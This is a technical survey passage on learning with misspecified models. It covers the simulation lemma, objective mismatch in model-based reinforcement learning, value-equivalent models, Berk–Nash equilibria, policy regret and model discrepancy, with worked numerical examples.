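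Exact rules are fragile, because a single 1 among the even bits refutes "every even bit is 0". Appel and Kosoy enlarge each credal set to include every distribution within a small distance of it. They do this to handle infinite classes, but it also helps here. The learner might then assume only that each even bit is 0 with a probability of at least 99%, and accept a slightly weaker guarantee. This covers rare exceptions that occur by chance, but not exceptions that an adversary chooses, since in those rounds the probability of a 0 is zero. A hypothesis that instead limited how often exceptions occur in the long run would have the same problem as the limit on average harm, because it would have to specify a period over which to count them.

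## Choosing models for the decisions they support

An incomplete hypothesis must still be true of the part of the world it describes. Other researchers drop even this requirement and ask only that a model's errors not lead to bad decisions. A map of an underground railway gets most distances wrong, but passengers can plan journeys with it because it shows which stations are connected.

Most of this work concerns model-based reinforcement learning. At each step, an agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. It uses records of these steps to fit a model, often called a world model, that predicts the reward and the next state from the current state and action. It then uses the model to estimate the value of different policies and follows the one with the highest estimate. A policy's value is its expected total reward, where a reward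 t steps ahead is weighted by γ^t. The discount factor γ is usually slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, the agent looks ahead about 1/(1 − γ) = 100 steps.

### How one-step errors add up

Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh's simulation lemma (2002) limits how much a model's errors can distort its estimate of a policy's value. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1. For every state and action, the model puts at most a share ε of the probability on the wrong next states, and its expected reward is off by at most r. The estimated value of any policy then differs from the true value by at most

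r/(1 − γ) + γε/(1 − γ)²

The second term contains the square of the horizon because a wrong prediction of the next state can also make every later reward wrong. With γ = 0.99, no policy can be worth more than 100. A reward error of 0.001 adds at most 0.1 to the difference, but misplacing 0.1% of the next-state probability can add 9.9.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that the formula overcounts, because over many steps it lets a model misplace more than all of the probability. Their replacement is

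1/(1 − γ) − (1 − r)/(1 − γ(1 − ε))

and no smaller bound is possible. For γ = 0.99 and r = 0, the two bounds are:

| Probability misplaced per step | Original bound | Tight bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 1% | 99 | 49.7 |
| 10% | 990 | 90.8 |

A simple example reaches the tight bound. An agent is in a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step forever, which is worth 100. Its model wrongly includes a 1% chance per step of falling into a state that gives no reward from then on, so the agent values staying at about 50. If it could instead move to a correctly modeled state that gives a reward of 0.6 at every step forever, it would move and lose 40. In general, an agent that plans perfectly with a wrong model loses at most twice the bound, because it may underrate the best policy and overrate its own.

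The lemma shows that keeping errors small everywhere is enough for good decisions, but not that it is necessary. Suppose the model also wrongly gave the second state a 1% chance of falling. Its estimates for the two options would then be about 50 and 30, and the agent would correctly stay. This second model has more errors than the first but leads to the better decision.

### Models trained to predict and used to plan

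Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named this problem in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. A model is usually trained to make the observed next states most probable, but it is then used to plan for high reward. The true model is best for both purposes, but if the class doesn't contain it, the best predictor may be a bad basis for planning.

Suppose a world produces 100 new bits in each round, all predictable from the past. Before seeing them, an agent presses one of two buttons, and the last bit determines which button pays a dollar. Model A predicts the first 99 bits perfectly and gives the last one a probability of 1/2. Model B predicts the last bit perfectly and gives each of the others a probability of 1/2. A's log loss is 0.69 nats per round and B's is 68.6, but an agent that plans with A wins half the time and one that plans with B always wins. If these are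 the only two hypotheses, each round multiplies the Bayesian odds in favour of A by 2⁹⁸. A lower learning rate only slows the shift towards A, and stacking also gives A all the weight.

Fitting irrelevant data can even make an agent do worse than choosing at random. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two options. The first gives a reward with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.3. Each also produces ten irrelevant bits, which are 1 with probability 0.1 for the first option and 0.9 for the second. If the model must use a single probability for an option's reward and all ten of its irrelevant bits, the best fit is about 0.16 for the first option and 0.85 for the second, so the agent always picks the worse option.

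Lambert and colleagues tested whether models with a higher likelihood lead to higher reward when used for planning, using 1,000 models of a cart balancing a pole and 2,400 models of a simulated running robot. Higher likelihood tended to go with higher reward on data from expert control, but this trend did not hold on data that covered more of the possible states. They also adjusted about 1% of a cart-pole model's parameters to lower the reward, while heavily penalizing any drop in likelihood. The reward fell from 176 to 98, and the likelihood slightly improved. This shows that a model with a good likelihood can still lead to bad planning, but because they searched for the model deliberately, it doesn't show how often ordinary training produces one like it.

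### Evidence from newer world models

In *Not All Errors Matter*, Wang, Fan and Huang (2026) controlled which variables their models got wrong. Their agent had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal on a small grid, and half of the 12 variables describing the state were irrelevant to the task. Two models had total errors within 1% of each other. The agent succeeded in 97% of episodes with the model whose errors were only in irrelevant variables, and in 37% with the model whose errors were mainly in relevant ones. The experiment's design guarantees part of this result, because the planner was told which variables were relevant and ignored the rest. When the researchers tried to use a learned model to estimate which variables were relevant, as a real user would have to, they reported a negative result.

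In *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance*, Cheung and He (2026) studied models that predict a compact summary of the next image instead of the image itself. In a block-pushing task, one extra round of training cut the prediction error by 32% and raised planning success from 90% to 94.4%. Four more rounds cut the remaining error by 11%, but success hardly changed. Across the 15 models saved after the first extra round, the correlation between error and success was −0.01. However, these models were all similarly accurate, and the tests could not detect differences of less than about four percentage points. In a navigation task, prediction error fell by 93% with no detectable improvement in planning.

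Sometimes poor decisions come from the planner. In *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026), the most accurate of three models reached distant goals least often, 12% of the time, while the least accurate reached them 54% of the time. The models also differed in how much history they used, which might explain the gap. A follow-up, *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026), argues that the model already contained everything needed to reach distant goals, and attributes the failures to the quantity that the planner minimized.

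Some world models generate videos of the predicted results of a robot's actions, and researchers often rank these models by how realistic the videos look. *Motubrain* (2026) cites a correlation of only 0.36 between the WorldArena benchmark's score for video realism and success in planning actions. *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (2026) likewise finds that video quality does not identify which decisions have low regret.

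Language models can also write world models as computer programs, which researchers check against a sample of real transitions. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) shows that such a check can miss a rarely used rule that a game depends on. If a rule applies in one transition out of 1,000, a check of 1,000 random transitions has about a 37% chance of missing it.

Ordinary prediction also has a theoretical justification. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that, from a Bayesian perspective, learning from one-step transitions is optimal because it preserves all the information that planning needs. But this requires the hypothesis class to contain the true environment. In the example with 100 bits, neither A nor B can hold all the information in the data, so the learner has to choose which information to discard.

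### Fitting a model to values

Farahmand, Barreto and Nikovski (2017), in *Value-Aware Loss Function for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, call log loss "an overkill" for planning. They use a value function V, which gives the expected total reward from each state onwards. When a planner evaluates an action, it needs only the average of V over the possible next states. Value-aware learning therefore penalizes the square of

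Σ P(s′) V(s′) − Σ M(s′) V(s′)

where P(s′) is the true probability of the next state s′ after that action, and M(s′) is the model's. In the example with 100 bits, V depends only on the last bit, so model B has zero loss.

V is unknown before planning, so the original method minimizes the loss for the worst V that the planner might use. *Iterative Value-Aware Model Learning* (Farahmand, 2018) explains how this loss relates to likelihood. The difference above is at most √(2 × KL divergence) times the largest absolute value of V, so a model close to the truth in KL divergence is also good for planning. But a model can be good for planning without being close in KL divergence. For example, if every state had the same value, any model would have zero value-aware loss.

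Farahmand's iterative method replaces the worst case with the value functions that the planner computes. The planner starts with immediate rewards and looks one step further ahead in each round. Before each round, the method fits a model that predicts the average of the current value function. Farahmand proves that the squared error in a round is at most that of the best model in the class, plus a term that shrinks as data accumulate. The proof requires the class to be convex but doesn't require it to contain the true environment.

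Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, generalize the idea. For a policy π and a function v of the state, define the update

T(π, v) = expected value of [reward + γ × v(next state)]

when the agent follows π for one step. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions if they give the same update for every pair, from every state. The corresponding loss adds up the differences between the model's updates and the true ones. Grimm and colleagues prove that a class may contain a value-equivalent model even though its maximum-likelihood model is not value equivalent. In their experiments, models fitted by this loss led to better policies than maximum-likelihood models, especially when the models had little capacity.

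Value equivalence leaves less freedom in the choice of model as the number of independent functions it must hold for grows. In a world with 100 states and four actions, a full table of transition probabilities has 39,600 free parameters. Requiring value equivalence for all policies and ten independent functions leaves up to 36,000 of them undetermined. With 100 independent functions, only the true table meets the requirement.

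MuZero, an agent that plays Go, chess and Atari games using a learned model, applies a similar principle. It turns its observations into a hidden state, a list of numbers. A network predicts the reward and the next hidden state for each possible action, and MuZero uses these predictions to search through sequences of moves. Training compares the predicted rewards, values and moves with targets from real play and search. The training objective doesn't require the hidden state to describe the board. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls this kind of model a "task-relevant misspecification".

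*Value Gradient weighted Model-Based* (2022) found that earlier value-aware losses had brought little benefit with deep networks. It proposed a compromise that penalizes ordinary prediction errors more heavily where they would change the value most.

Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025) prove in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* that MuZero's loss can favour a wrong model when it is used to train models that make random predictions. Suppose the next state is equally likely to be worth 0 or 1. The true model predicts each value half the time, so the squared difference between its predictions and the actual values averages 0.5. A model that always predicts a state worth 0.6 has a lower average squared difference, 0.26, although the correct average value is 0.5. Subtracting an estimate of the variance of the model's predictions fixes this when the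 aim is to learn the model. Deterministic models avoid the problem, and Voelcker and colleagues show that they can get average values right for a single step even in a random environment.

Lee and colleagues train a network to choose directly, without a world model, which of two machine-learning programs will score higher when run. After training on 5,000 pairs with known results, it was right on 79.4% of new pairs. DeepSeek-V3.2, a language model that reasoned about how each program would run, was right on 61.5% of a larger set that included these pairs. The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of choosing directly, because DeepSeek-V3.2 had no training on those results. Lee and colleagues also prove that predicting the run cannot beat the best direct choice based on the same information, but this does not establish which approach works better for a learner with limited capacity.

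### Why the data must come from the planner's own states

Even a suitable loss function gives a poor model if the data come from the wrong states. For example, an expert's helicopter flights consist almost entirely of stable flight. A policy planned with a model fitted to those flights may bring the helicopter into positions that the expert never reached, where the model's predictions are poor.

Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, analyse this without assuming that the class contains the true system. If an agent fits a model to one batch of data and plans with it perfectly, its extra cost relative to any rival policy is at most

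½ (c_plan + c_rival) × H × (model's average error on the data)

Here H grows with the square of the horizon, as in the simulation lemma. The mismatch factor c is the largest ratio of how often a policy visits a state-action pair to how often that pair appears in the data. If the planned policy spends 10% of its time on state-action pairs that make up 0.1% of the data, c_plan is at least 100. High values are likely in practice because the model may badly underestimate costs where data are scarce, and the planner then steers towards those states.

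Ross and Bagnell remove c_plan by collecting data repeatedly. In each round, half of the new data come from running the current policy and half from a fixed exploration method, such as an expert's flights. The agent refits the model to all the data so far and plans again. If an online learning algorithm chooses the models, the extra cost of the best policy found is at most

c_rival × H × (average error of the best model in the class + average regret)

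and the regret term goes to zero. The low-regret algorithms discussed earlier can therefore help an agent that acts, because the bound allows each policy to change where the next data come from. The exploration data remain necessary. Without them, the agent could settle on a poor policy whose consequences it predicts well, one way in which a learner's own actions can sustain a false belief.

The guarantee depends on some model in the class having a low error on the combined data. If none does, the user at least finds out that the class is inadequate, whereas training on a single batch can give a low training error and a bad policy. One version of a simulated helicopter test included a control delay that the models could not represent. The repeated method learned to hover with every exploration method tried, while the batch method succeeded with only one. The repeated method also eventually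 outperformed the expert controller.

### When a small error hides the right action

A class with a small error everywhere can be much worse than one that contains the truth when the agent must find the rewards itself. Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019) show this in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* for models that are linear in d features, which are numbers describing each state and action. Even if such a model approximates all rewards and transitions to within about √(H/d), where H is now the number of steps in an episode, the agent may need exponentially many episodes to find a good policy.

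The core of the proof is a problem in which exactly one action gives a reward of 1 and all the others give 0. Each action has a vector of d features, and these vectors are almost perpendicular to one another. A linear model that uses the rewarded action's vector as its weights predicts 1 for that action and nearly 0 for every other. With 10,000 features and an allowed error of 0.1, there can be about 72 billion such actions. The class therefore contains an accurate model, but each failed attempt rules out only one action, so the agent may have to try billions.

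Dimension matters because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with d × error². Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019), in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*, obtain a positive result by accepting a less good action. After trying relatively few actions, a learner can find one whose reward is within a constant multiple of

error × √d

of the best. With 10,000 features and an error of 0.1, this is 10, which guarantees nothing when rewards lie between 0 and 1. With an error of 0.001 it is 0.1. They extend the result to reinforcement learning with a simulator that the learner can start from any state.

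Van Roy and Dong (2019), in *Comments on the Du-Kakade-Wang-Yang Lower Bounds*, add that the features in the hard example approximate the rewards well but carry little information about where the reward is. If the features are informative enough and the approximation accurate enough, the agent can find the rewarding action efficiently. Du and colleagues also note that a fixed set of suitable data would remove the difficulty, so the obstacle is exploration rather than fitting the model.

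### When the reward changes

The main objection to fitting a model to one reward is that the reward may change. If the 17th bit starts to determine which button gives the reward, model B becomes useless and model A becomes perfect. Wang and colleagues found that the ranking of models with the same total error reversed in their grid world when they changed the task so that a previously irrelevant colour showed which of two goals was safe.

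MuZero has related weaknesses. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He and colleagues, 2023) finds that its model evaluates unfamiliar policies poorly even when the reward stays the same. The search partly compensates because it favours actions that MuZero already rates highly, for which the model is more accurate. *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2022) describes a case where the reward changes in one region and the agent gets new experience only there. MuZero keeps its old value estimates elsewhere, so it may keep heading for a reward that is no longer the best. This failure comes from the stored values as well as the model, so even an agent with a perfect model could fail this way if it relied on outdated values.

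Grimm and colleagues' framework allows a partial reply, since a designer can require equivalence for more functions than one task needs. If every value function the agent can represent is a weighted sum of 20 features, a model that gives the right updates for those features gives the right updates for every such value function. The agent can then use the same model for many rewards, provided it learns each new reward and the features can represent the resulting values. But the more policies and functions the designer requires equivalence for, the fewer wrong models are acceptable. A later section discusses a theorem that general competence requires an accurate world model.

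When capacity is limited, even a general predictor leaves something out, so it is not automatically safer. If each of the 100 bits is equally likely to decide the next reward, an agent using A will press the right button 99.5% of the time and one using B 50.5%. If the last bit decides the reward more than half the time, B does better. The choice therefore depends on which rewards the agent expects to face.

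## Whether the guarantees survive when the learner acts

Most of the guarantees so far concern forecasts of outcomes the forecaster does not influence. Once a learner acts, its choices determine which data it sees, so the hypothesis that fits best can change when its behaviour changes. Its choices also determine which outcomes remain possible, so a fair comparison with another strategy has to include the opportunities the learner has created or destroyed.

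### A seller who never settles

*Learning in mis-specified models and the possibility of cycles* (Nyarko, 1991) showed that a seller with a wrong model of demand may keep changing its mind forever. Suppose a seller chooses how many units, q, to sell each week. The price is 12 − 1.5q plus random noise, but the seller considers only two demand curves, a flat one (8 − 0.5q) and a steep one (16 − 2q). Revenue is q times the price, so the best quantity is 8 if the flat curve is right and 4 if the steep one is.

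| Quantity | Price on the flat curve | Price on the steep curve | True average price | True average revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 6 | 8 | 6 | 24 |

A seller who believes the flat curve sells 8 units and gets exactly the prices the steep curve predicts. The seller then switches to the steep curve, sells 4 units, and gets exactly the prices the flat curve predicts. The best quantity is 4, but selling 4 units produces evidence against the belief that led the seller to choose 4.

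If the noise is normal with variance 1, a week at q = 8 moves the log odds towards the steep curve by 4²/2 = 8 nats on average, and a week at q = 4 moves them back by 2²/2 = 2 nats, so four weeks at 4 offset one week at 8. A seller who always acts on the likelier curve therefore sells 8 units in about a fifth of the weeks and earns 0.8 × 24 = 19.2 a week on average, when 24 was possible. A lower learning rate shrinks both movements by the same factor, so it doesn't change the share of weeks spent at each quantity.

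The forecasting guarantee still holds. With equal prior weights, the seller's total log loss never exceeds that of the better curve by more than 0.693 nats, although each curve loses about 1.6 nats a week more than the truth. But this bound compares forecasts of the prices that the seller's own choices produced, and does not limit the lost revenue, which grows by 4.8 every week.

### Equilibrium between beliefs and actions

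Economists describe the possible resting points of such a process with a concept that Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, introduced. For a strategy σ that takes action a with probability σ(a), they measure the error of a hypothesis θ by

K(σ, θ) = Σ σ(a) × KL(true outcomes of a ‖ θ's forecast for a)

A strategy is a Berk–Nash equilibrium if it is optimal under some belief that puts probability only on the hypotheses with the smallest K. The strategy and the closest hypotheses thus depend on each other. Actions that the learner never takes have no weight in K, so the learner can be badly wrong about them.

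The seller has no equilibrium in which it always sells the same quantity, but it has one in which it sells 8 units a fifth of the time. The two curves then fit equally well, and a seller who gives the flat curve a probability of 80% expects 25.6 from either of the two quantities but actually earns 19.2.

Esponda and Pouzo prove that an equilibrium always exists when the sets of actions and outcomes are finite. They also prove that when learners maximize their immediate payoff and payoffs include small random shocks, any behaviour the learners settle on is an equilibrium. Neither result shows that behaviour will settle or that the equilibrium is a good one. In one of their examples, an instructor praises good performances, criticizes bad ones and ignores regression to the mean. Students tend to do better after an unusually bad performance whatever the instructor says, so the instructor concludes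 that criticism works and criticizes too much.

A wrong model can also lead to the right action. For example, a worker may face a progressive income tax but believe that the marginal rate is constant. If their model allows for a fixed amount on top, they learn the correct average marginal rate around their actual income and work the optimal amount. If they assume instead that the tax is proportional to income, they mistake the average rate for the higher marginal rate and work too much.

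*Limit Points of Endogenous Misspecified Learning* (Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack, 2021) shows that, without payoff shocks, a learner can settle on a single action only if that action is optimal under every belief over the closest hypotheses, since its beliefs may keep shifting among those hypotheses.

### Convergence, cycles and harmful beliefs

In *Active learning with a misspecified prior*, Fudenberg, Romanyuk and Strack (2017) work out exactly when beliefs converge for a learner with two hypotheses. Beliefs can converge to certainty in a hypothesis if the action that is best under it produces data that favour it. They can also converge to an intermediate point if the learner chooses an action for which both hypotheses imply the same forecast. If neither is possible, beliefs never converge.

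Suppose the seller can also sell 5⅓ units, where both curves predict a price of 5⅓. A seller who cares only about this week's revenue will eventually choose this quantity and never leave it. The true average price there is 4, so both curves are wrong by the same amount and the data never change the odds between them. A patient enough seller avoids this quantity because it expects to profit from learning which curve is right, and it keeps switching between 8 and 4 units forever. Patience lowers revenue in this case, since the short-sighted seller earns about 21.3 a week and the patient one earns 19.2.

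*Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (Dai, Chen and Qian, 2026) studies Thompson sampling, in which the learner acts on a hypothesis drawn at random from its posterior. With two hypotheses that favour different actions, the paper finds three patterns. The original seller fits the self-defeating pattern, in which each hypothesis loses support when the learner acts on it. The posterior then fluctuates forever, and total regret grows in proportion to time.

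In the self-confirming pattern, each hypothesis gains support when the learner acts on it. If true demand were 12 − q, selling 8 units would bring a price of 4, as the flat curve predicts, and selling 4 units would bring a price of 8, as the steep curve predicts. The seller would settle on one of the curves, depending on early luck, and earn 32 a week with perfectly accurate forecasts, never discovering that selling 6 units earns 36.

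In the third pattern, one hypothesis fits better whichever action the learner takes, and the posterior converges to it. This helps only if the better-fitting hypothesis also leads to the better action. If true demand were 9.5 − 0.875q, the flat curve would fit better at both quantities, so the seller would settle on 8 units and earn 20 a week instead of the 24 it could earn by selling 4. This is the objective mismatch from the previous section.

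Learning can also make a good decision worse. Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2018), in *Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning*, study a person who overestimates their own ability and never revises that estimate. Let output be

ability + φ − loss from choosing an action that does not match φ

where φ is an outside factor, such as the talent of the person's team. Suppose a manager overestimates their ability by 1 and starts out right about φ, and that each unit of mismatch costs 0.9. If the manager could not change the action, the disappointing results would lead them to underestimate φ by about 0.53, with no loss of output. A manager who adjusts the action to fit this belief lowers output, blames φ again and adjusts further. The process ends with φ underestimated by 10 and output down by 9. The manager's forecasts of average output are then exactly right, so comparing them with results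 will not expose the mistake. A manager who underestimated their ability by 1 would lose less than 0.5, because the first wrong adjustment lowers output and so corrects the excessive optimism about φ.

*Experimental Evidence on Misguided Learning* supports this mechanism. It found that letting biased participants experiment and gather new information did not help them and sometimes made matters worse.

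Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2021) give more general conditions for convergence, which cover some problems with a continuous range of actions where a single number summarizes the learner's beliefs. Lanzani (2025), in *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, considers an agent who suspects that none of its models is true and hedges against this more strongly when they fit past data poorly. The agent may end up maximizing expected utility or preparing for the worst case, depending on how quickly unexplained evidence makes it dissatisfied with its models. Its behaviour can also cycle, because its concern fades whenever its models fit well.

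### When a correct model is not enough

If the seller added the true demand curve to its two hypotheses, it would eventually settle on 4 units, because acting on either wrong curve produces evidence for the true one. But realizability does not always lead to good actions. *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I* (Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto, December 2026) proves that a Bayesian with a correctly specified model of a straight-line relation will generally fail to learn the relation if its action varies smoothly with its beliefs.

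Suppose that spending x on advertising costs x²/2 and brings in average sales of 10 + 2x. The best choice is x = 2. An advertiser who believes that average sales are 11 + x will choose x = 1 and see average sales of 12, as they expected. To learn the slope, they would have to vary their spending. But their spending varies less as their beliefs settle, so the total information they get about the slope stays limited. For almost every true line that meets their conditions, Kaji and colleagues show that the estimated slope converges to a wrong value with probability one. Their result does not cover learners who value information for its future use or who deliberately experiment.

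### Regret when the environment remembers

The seller could also ignore its models, try both quantities and compare the revenue. This is a bandit problem, in which the learner sees the result of the action it took but not what other actions would have brought. Algorithms for this problem have low regret against the best fixed action without assuming that any model is true.

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, point out that low regret can be meaningless if the environment reacts to earlier actions. Ordinary regret asks how the learner would have done if it had changed its actions while the environment's responses stayed the same. Policy regret also takes into account how the environment would have responded:

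policy regret = (learner's total loss) − (total loss of the best alternative, if the learner had followed it from the start)

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, let mutual cooperation give each player 3 points, mutual defection 1, and lone defection 5 to the defector and 0 to the other player. A player who always defects against tit-for-tat gets 5 points in the first round and 1 in each later round, for a total of 1,004 over 1,000 rounds. The defector's ordinary regret is zero, because defecting was the best reply to each move the opponent made. Always cooperating would have earned 3,000 points, so the defector's policy regret is 1,996.

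No algorithm can guarantee low policy regret in every environment. The environment could punish the learner forever for its first action, when another first action would have led to no losses at all. Arora and colleagues therefore assume that the environment reacts only to the current action and the last m actions. Their method repeats each action for a batch of τ rounds and passes the average loss to an ordinary bandit algorithm. If that algorithm's regret over J rounds is R(J), the policy regret against the best fixed action over T rounds is at most

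τ × R(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ

The middle term covers the rounds at the start of each batch, when the environment is still reacting to the previous batch. With a million rounds, m = 1 and R(J) = √J, batches of 100 rounds give a bound of 20,100, or about 0.02 per round.

### Mistakes that cannot be undone

Limited memory rules out permanent consequences, which prevent a learner from guaranteeing low regret unless it knows about them in advance. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* describes two environments in which the first move sends the agent permanently to either "Heaven" or "Hell", and the move that leads to Heaven in one leads to Hell in the other. No policy can have low regret in both, even though both are in the agent's hypothesis class. Low regret is possible in some classes where the agent can recover from every mistake, for example if there are finitely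 many states and it can always get from any one to any other.

Low regret within the class does not ensure sensible behaviour outside it. Suppose an agent considers only environments whose observations do not depend on the past. It could follow the rule "take the bad action until the observations stop alternating between 0 and 1, then always take the good action". If the observations are fair coin flips, the agent takes only about two bad actions on average. If the observations always alternate, it takes the bad action forever.

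Choosing the policy that is best on average under the prior excludes some of these rules, but not all. In another of the essay's examples, the agent keeps receiving messages in Morse code promising a large reward later if it takes an action that lowers its reward now. Each promise is false, and a new message follows with a later date. Under a contrived prior, the Bayes-optimal agent obeys the messages for a substantial part of its life, although none of its hypotheses contains a permanent trap.

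AIXI faces the same difficulty. The Solomonoff mixture's bound on log loss holds for every sequence because all the hypotheses forecast the outcomes that the learner sees. There is no known counterpart for AIXI's rewards. AIXI maximizes its average reward over the environments in its class, which does not constrain how well it does in an environment with zero weight. Demski and Garrabrant note that AIXI does reasonably well in all computable environments "under some assumptions". AIXI's known optimality results all assume that the true environment is in the class. That assumption alone does not guarantee that AIXI does well, since the Heaven and Hell environments are both computable.

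An agent that is part of its world may be able to predict its own choice, which creates a further problem. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that can take either $5 or $10 and looks for a proof about which choice pays more. If it takes the $5, the statement "I take the $10" is false, and in logic a false statement implies anything, including that the agent gets nothing. With enough time to search, the agent finds a proof that taking the $10 would get it nothing, and takes the $5 because of that proof. A guarantee that such an agent acts well first requires a sound way to determine what its other actions would have led to.

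### What each approach can promise an agent

| Approach | Guarantee about actions | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Enlarging the class with reflective oracles | Near-best responses in the long run | The truth is in the class, and all agents share the oracle |
| Ordinary Bayesian updating | None in general | If behaviour settles, it is at a Berk–Nash equilibrium, which may be poor |
| Stacking and calibration | None in general | Their guarantees concern forecasts |
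| Low regret | Nearly as good as the best fixed action | The environment forgets past actions quickly |
| Infra-Bayesianism | At least about what a true partial hypothesis guarantees | Such a hypothesis is in the class, and the class is learnable |
| Refitting a model to the planner's own data | Nearly as good as a rival policy | Some model is accurate on these data, and exploration covers the rival's states |

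The seller's problem shows both the strength and the weakness of partial hypotheses. Suppose the seller assumes only that the price distribution is some mixture of what the two curves predict. This is true at 4 and 8 units, and a seller who picks the quantity with the best worst case chooses 4 units and earns the full 24. But if 5⅓ units is also an option, the same rule chooses it, because both curves predict revenue of about 28.4. The partial hypothesis is false at that quantity, and the seller earns 21.3.

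The low-regret approach needs no true hypothesis, but its guarantee weakens when there are many actions or policies to compare. A bandit learner sees the result of only one action in each round, whereas a forecaster sees how every expert did. The regret bound that Arora and colleagues quote for Exp3, a standard bandit algorithm, is √(7Tk ln k) for k actions over T rounds. With 100 actions and 10,000 rounds, this is about 5,700, compared with 152 for the forecaster with 100 experts. With a million policies, this bound guarantees nothing until about 97 million rounds.

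Learners use models to avoid trying every policy, because a model can predict the results of untried ones. If the model is wrong, those predictions can be wrong without the learner noticing. Du and colleagues' example, in which only one of billions of actions is rewarded, shows that even a model with small errors everywhere may still leave the learner with a long search. A general solution therefore has to assume something about the environment.

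To settle the question, a theorem would have to show that a learner with limited computing power can achieve low policy regret against a very large set of policies without trying most of them. It would have to rely on an assumption that is weaker than realizability and that the learner could plausibly check. Ross and Bagnell's result for refitted models comes close, because the learner can measure its models' errors on the data it collects. But someone still has to supply exploration data that cover the states a good policy would visit, and in an unfamiliar environment nobody may know which states those are.

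## Whether matching the best hypothesis is enough

Even a learner that never influences its data can hold false beliefs while meeting every best-in-class guarantee, because these guarantees ensure only that it performs nearly as well as the best hypothesis available. Some researchers think we cannot reasonably expect more from a limited learner. Others want truth-tracking, meaning that the learner's beliefs come to match the world, including its causal relationships and unobserved quantities.

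### The case for the modest standard

The main argument for settling for low regret is that a learner can always achieve it. Under log loss, ordinary Bayesian updating does so on any sequence. No method can guarantee convergence to the truth in the same way, because for every forecasting program there is a computable sequence on which its forecasts fail to converge. Converging to the truth therefore always depends on an assumption about the world that the learner usually cannot check, whereas it can calculate its regret from its own records.

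The standard also becomes more demanding as the class grows, while the limit on total regret rises slowly. With equal weights, going from two hypotheses to a million raises that limit from 0.693 nats to 13.8, however much data the learner sees. Someone who is unhappy with the best hypothesis can therefore add better ones. Demski and Garrabrant suggest treating the hypotheses as experts and each posterior weight as the learner's trust in one expert, which makes sense even if every expert is wrong.

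But the best expert may predict poorly. The coin learner lost 83.7 nats over 100 flips with zero regret, whereas the true probabilities would have lost 69.3. Outcome indistinguishability is a stricter standard because the forecasts must pass tests against real outcomes, though those tests still cover only what someone can observe.

### What good forecasts leave out

Demski and Garrabrant's list of possible failures includes wrong latent variables and wrong causal structure, neither of which necessarily affects the forecasts. They also describe a related problem, the "ontological crisis", which occurs when something an agent values is missing from a better model. For example, people care about friends and houses, which are part of their everyday models of the world but not of a description in terms of atoms. A learner that switches models whenever another one predicts better may end up with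 a model in which it cannot express its own goal.

Jenný Brynjarsdóttir and Anthony O'Hagan studied the problem of unobserved quantities in *Learning about physical parameters* (2014), using what they call the simple machine. The machine turns effort x into work y. Without friction it would produce y = βx, where the efficiency β is 0.65. Friction reduces this to

y = 0.65x / (1 + 0.05x)

The learner ignores friction and considers only straight lines through the origin. O'Hagan (2016), in *UQ and Inverting Imperfect Models*, gives its estimates of β for different samples, with the posterior standard deviations in brackets:

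| Observations | Efforts from 0.1 to 2 | Efforts from 0.1 to 4 | Efforts from 2 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.549 (0.063) | 0.562 (0.029) | 0.533 (0.023) |
| 31 | 0.656 (0.038) | 0.570 (0.017) | 0.529 (0.011) |
| 91 | 0.611 (0.021) | 0.571 (0.012) | 0.528 (0.007) |
| Unlimited | 0.605 (0) | 0.565 (0) | 0.529 (0) |

More data make the learner more confident in a wrong value, and that value depends on the range of efforts observed. With 91 observations at efforts from 0.1 to 4, the true efficiency is more than six standard deviations from the estimate. At efforts from 2 to 6, it is about 17 standard deviations away.

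The model nevertheless fits well. For efforts between 0.1 and 4, the best line is never off by more than 0.1, while the standard deviations in the table imply measurement noise of roughly 0.25, so the line's average log loss is only about 0.02 nats per observation higher than the truth's. A line with the true efficiency, a slope of 0.65, would forecast worse. At an effort of 4, the machine produces 2.17 units of work, the best-fitting line predicts 2.26, and the line with the true efficiency predicts 2.6.

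The learner's model is therefore largely adequate for someone who only wants forecasts in this range. But suppose an engineer is considering an expensive lubricant that would remove the friction. Output at an effort of 4 would rise by 20%, to 2.6, but the learner's model predicts no gain because it contains no friction.

The obvious repair is to admit that the model is incomplete. Marc Kennedy and O'Hagan proposed in 2001 to add an unknown curve δ(x), the model discrepancy:

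observation = βx + δ(x) + noise

They gave δ a prior that favours smooth curves centred on zero. For the simple machine, this makes the posterior for β much wider and stops it from getting worse as data accumulate, although it still misses 0.65. Forecasts within the range of the data become accurate and keep improving, but forecasts far outside it do not, because the data contain no information about δ there.

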